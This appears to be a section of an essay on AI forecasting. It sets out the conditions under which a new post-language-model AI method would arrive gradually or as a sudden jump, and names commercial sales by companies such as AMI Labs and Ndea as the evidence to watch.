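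### Conditions for each outcome

A scaling skeptic has good reason to expect gradual progress in capability if most of these conditions hold:

- AGI needs several more inventions, and each makes AI noticeably more useful when it arrives.
- The early versions of the new method are inefficient but good enough to sell, so people use them for years while developers improve them.
- AI companies take up the new method when it is only slightly better than language models.
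- Progress depends on new kinds of chips, slow physical experiments or data that only people can provide.

The same doubt about scaling fits a later sudden jump if these hold instead:

- One idea, or one very weak part, is holding back everything else.
- The method doesn't start by imitating people, so its early versions can't compete with language models and get little attention.
- It runs well on chips that companies already own.
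- Language models, or the new system itself, can do much of the research needed to finish it.

Whether AI's *effects* are gradual depends mostly on whether people still have to fit it into organizations and check its work, and this has little to do with scaling.

Two conditions that favor a jump are already visible, since the chips exist and language models do a growing share of AI research. The best evidence for a gradual arrival would be sales. If companies such as AMI Labs and Ndea can sell systems that are still far below human level for jobs that language models do badly, then at least one new method will have become useful before it became powerful. If they publish promising research for years but sell almost nothing, that could mean either that the method doesn't work or that a jump is still to come.
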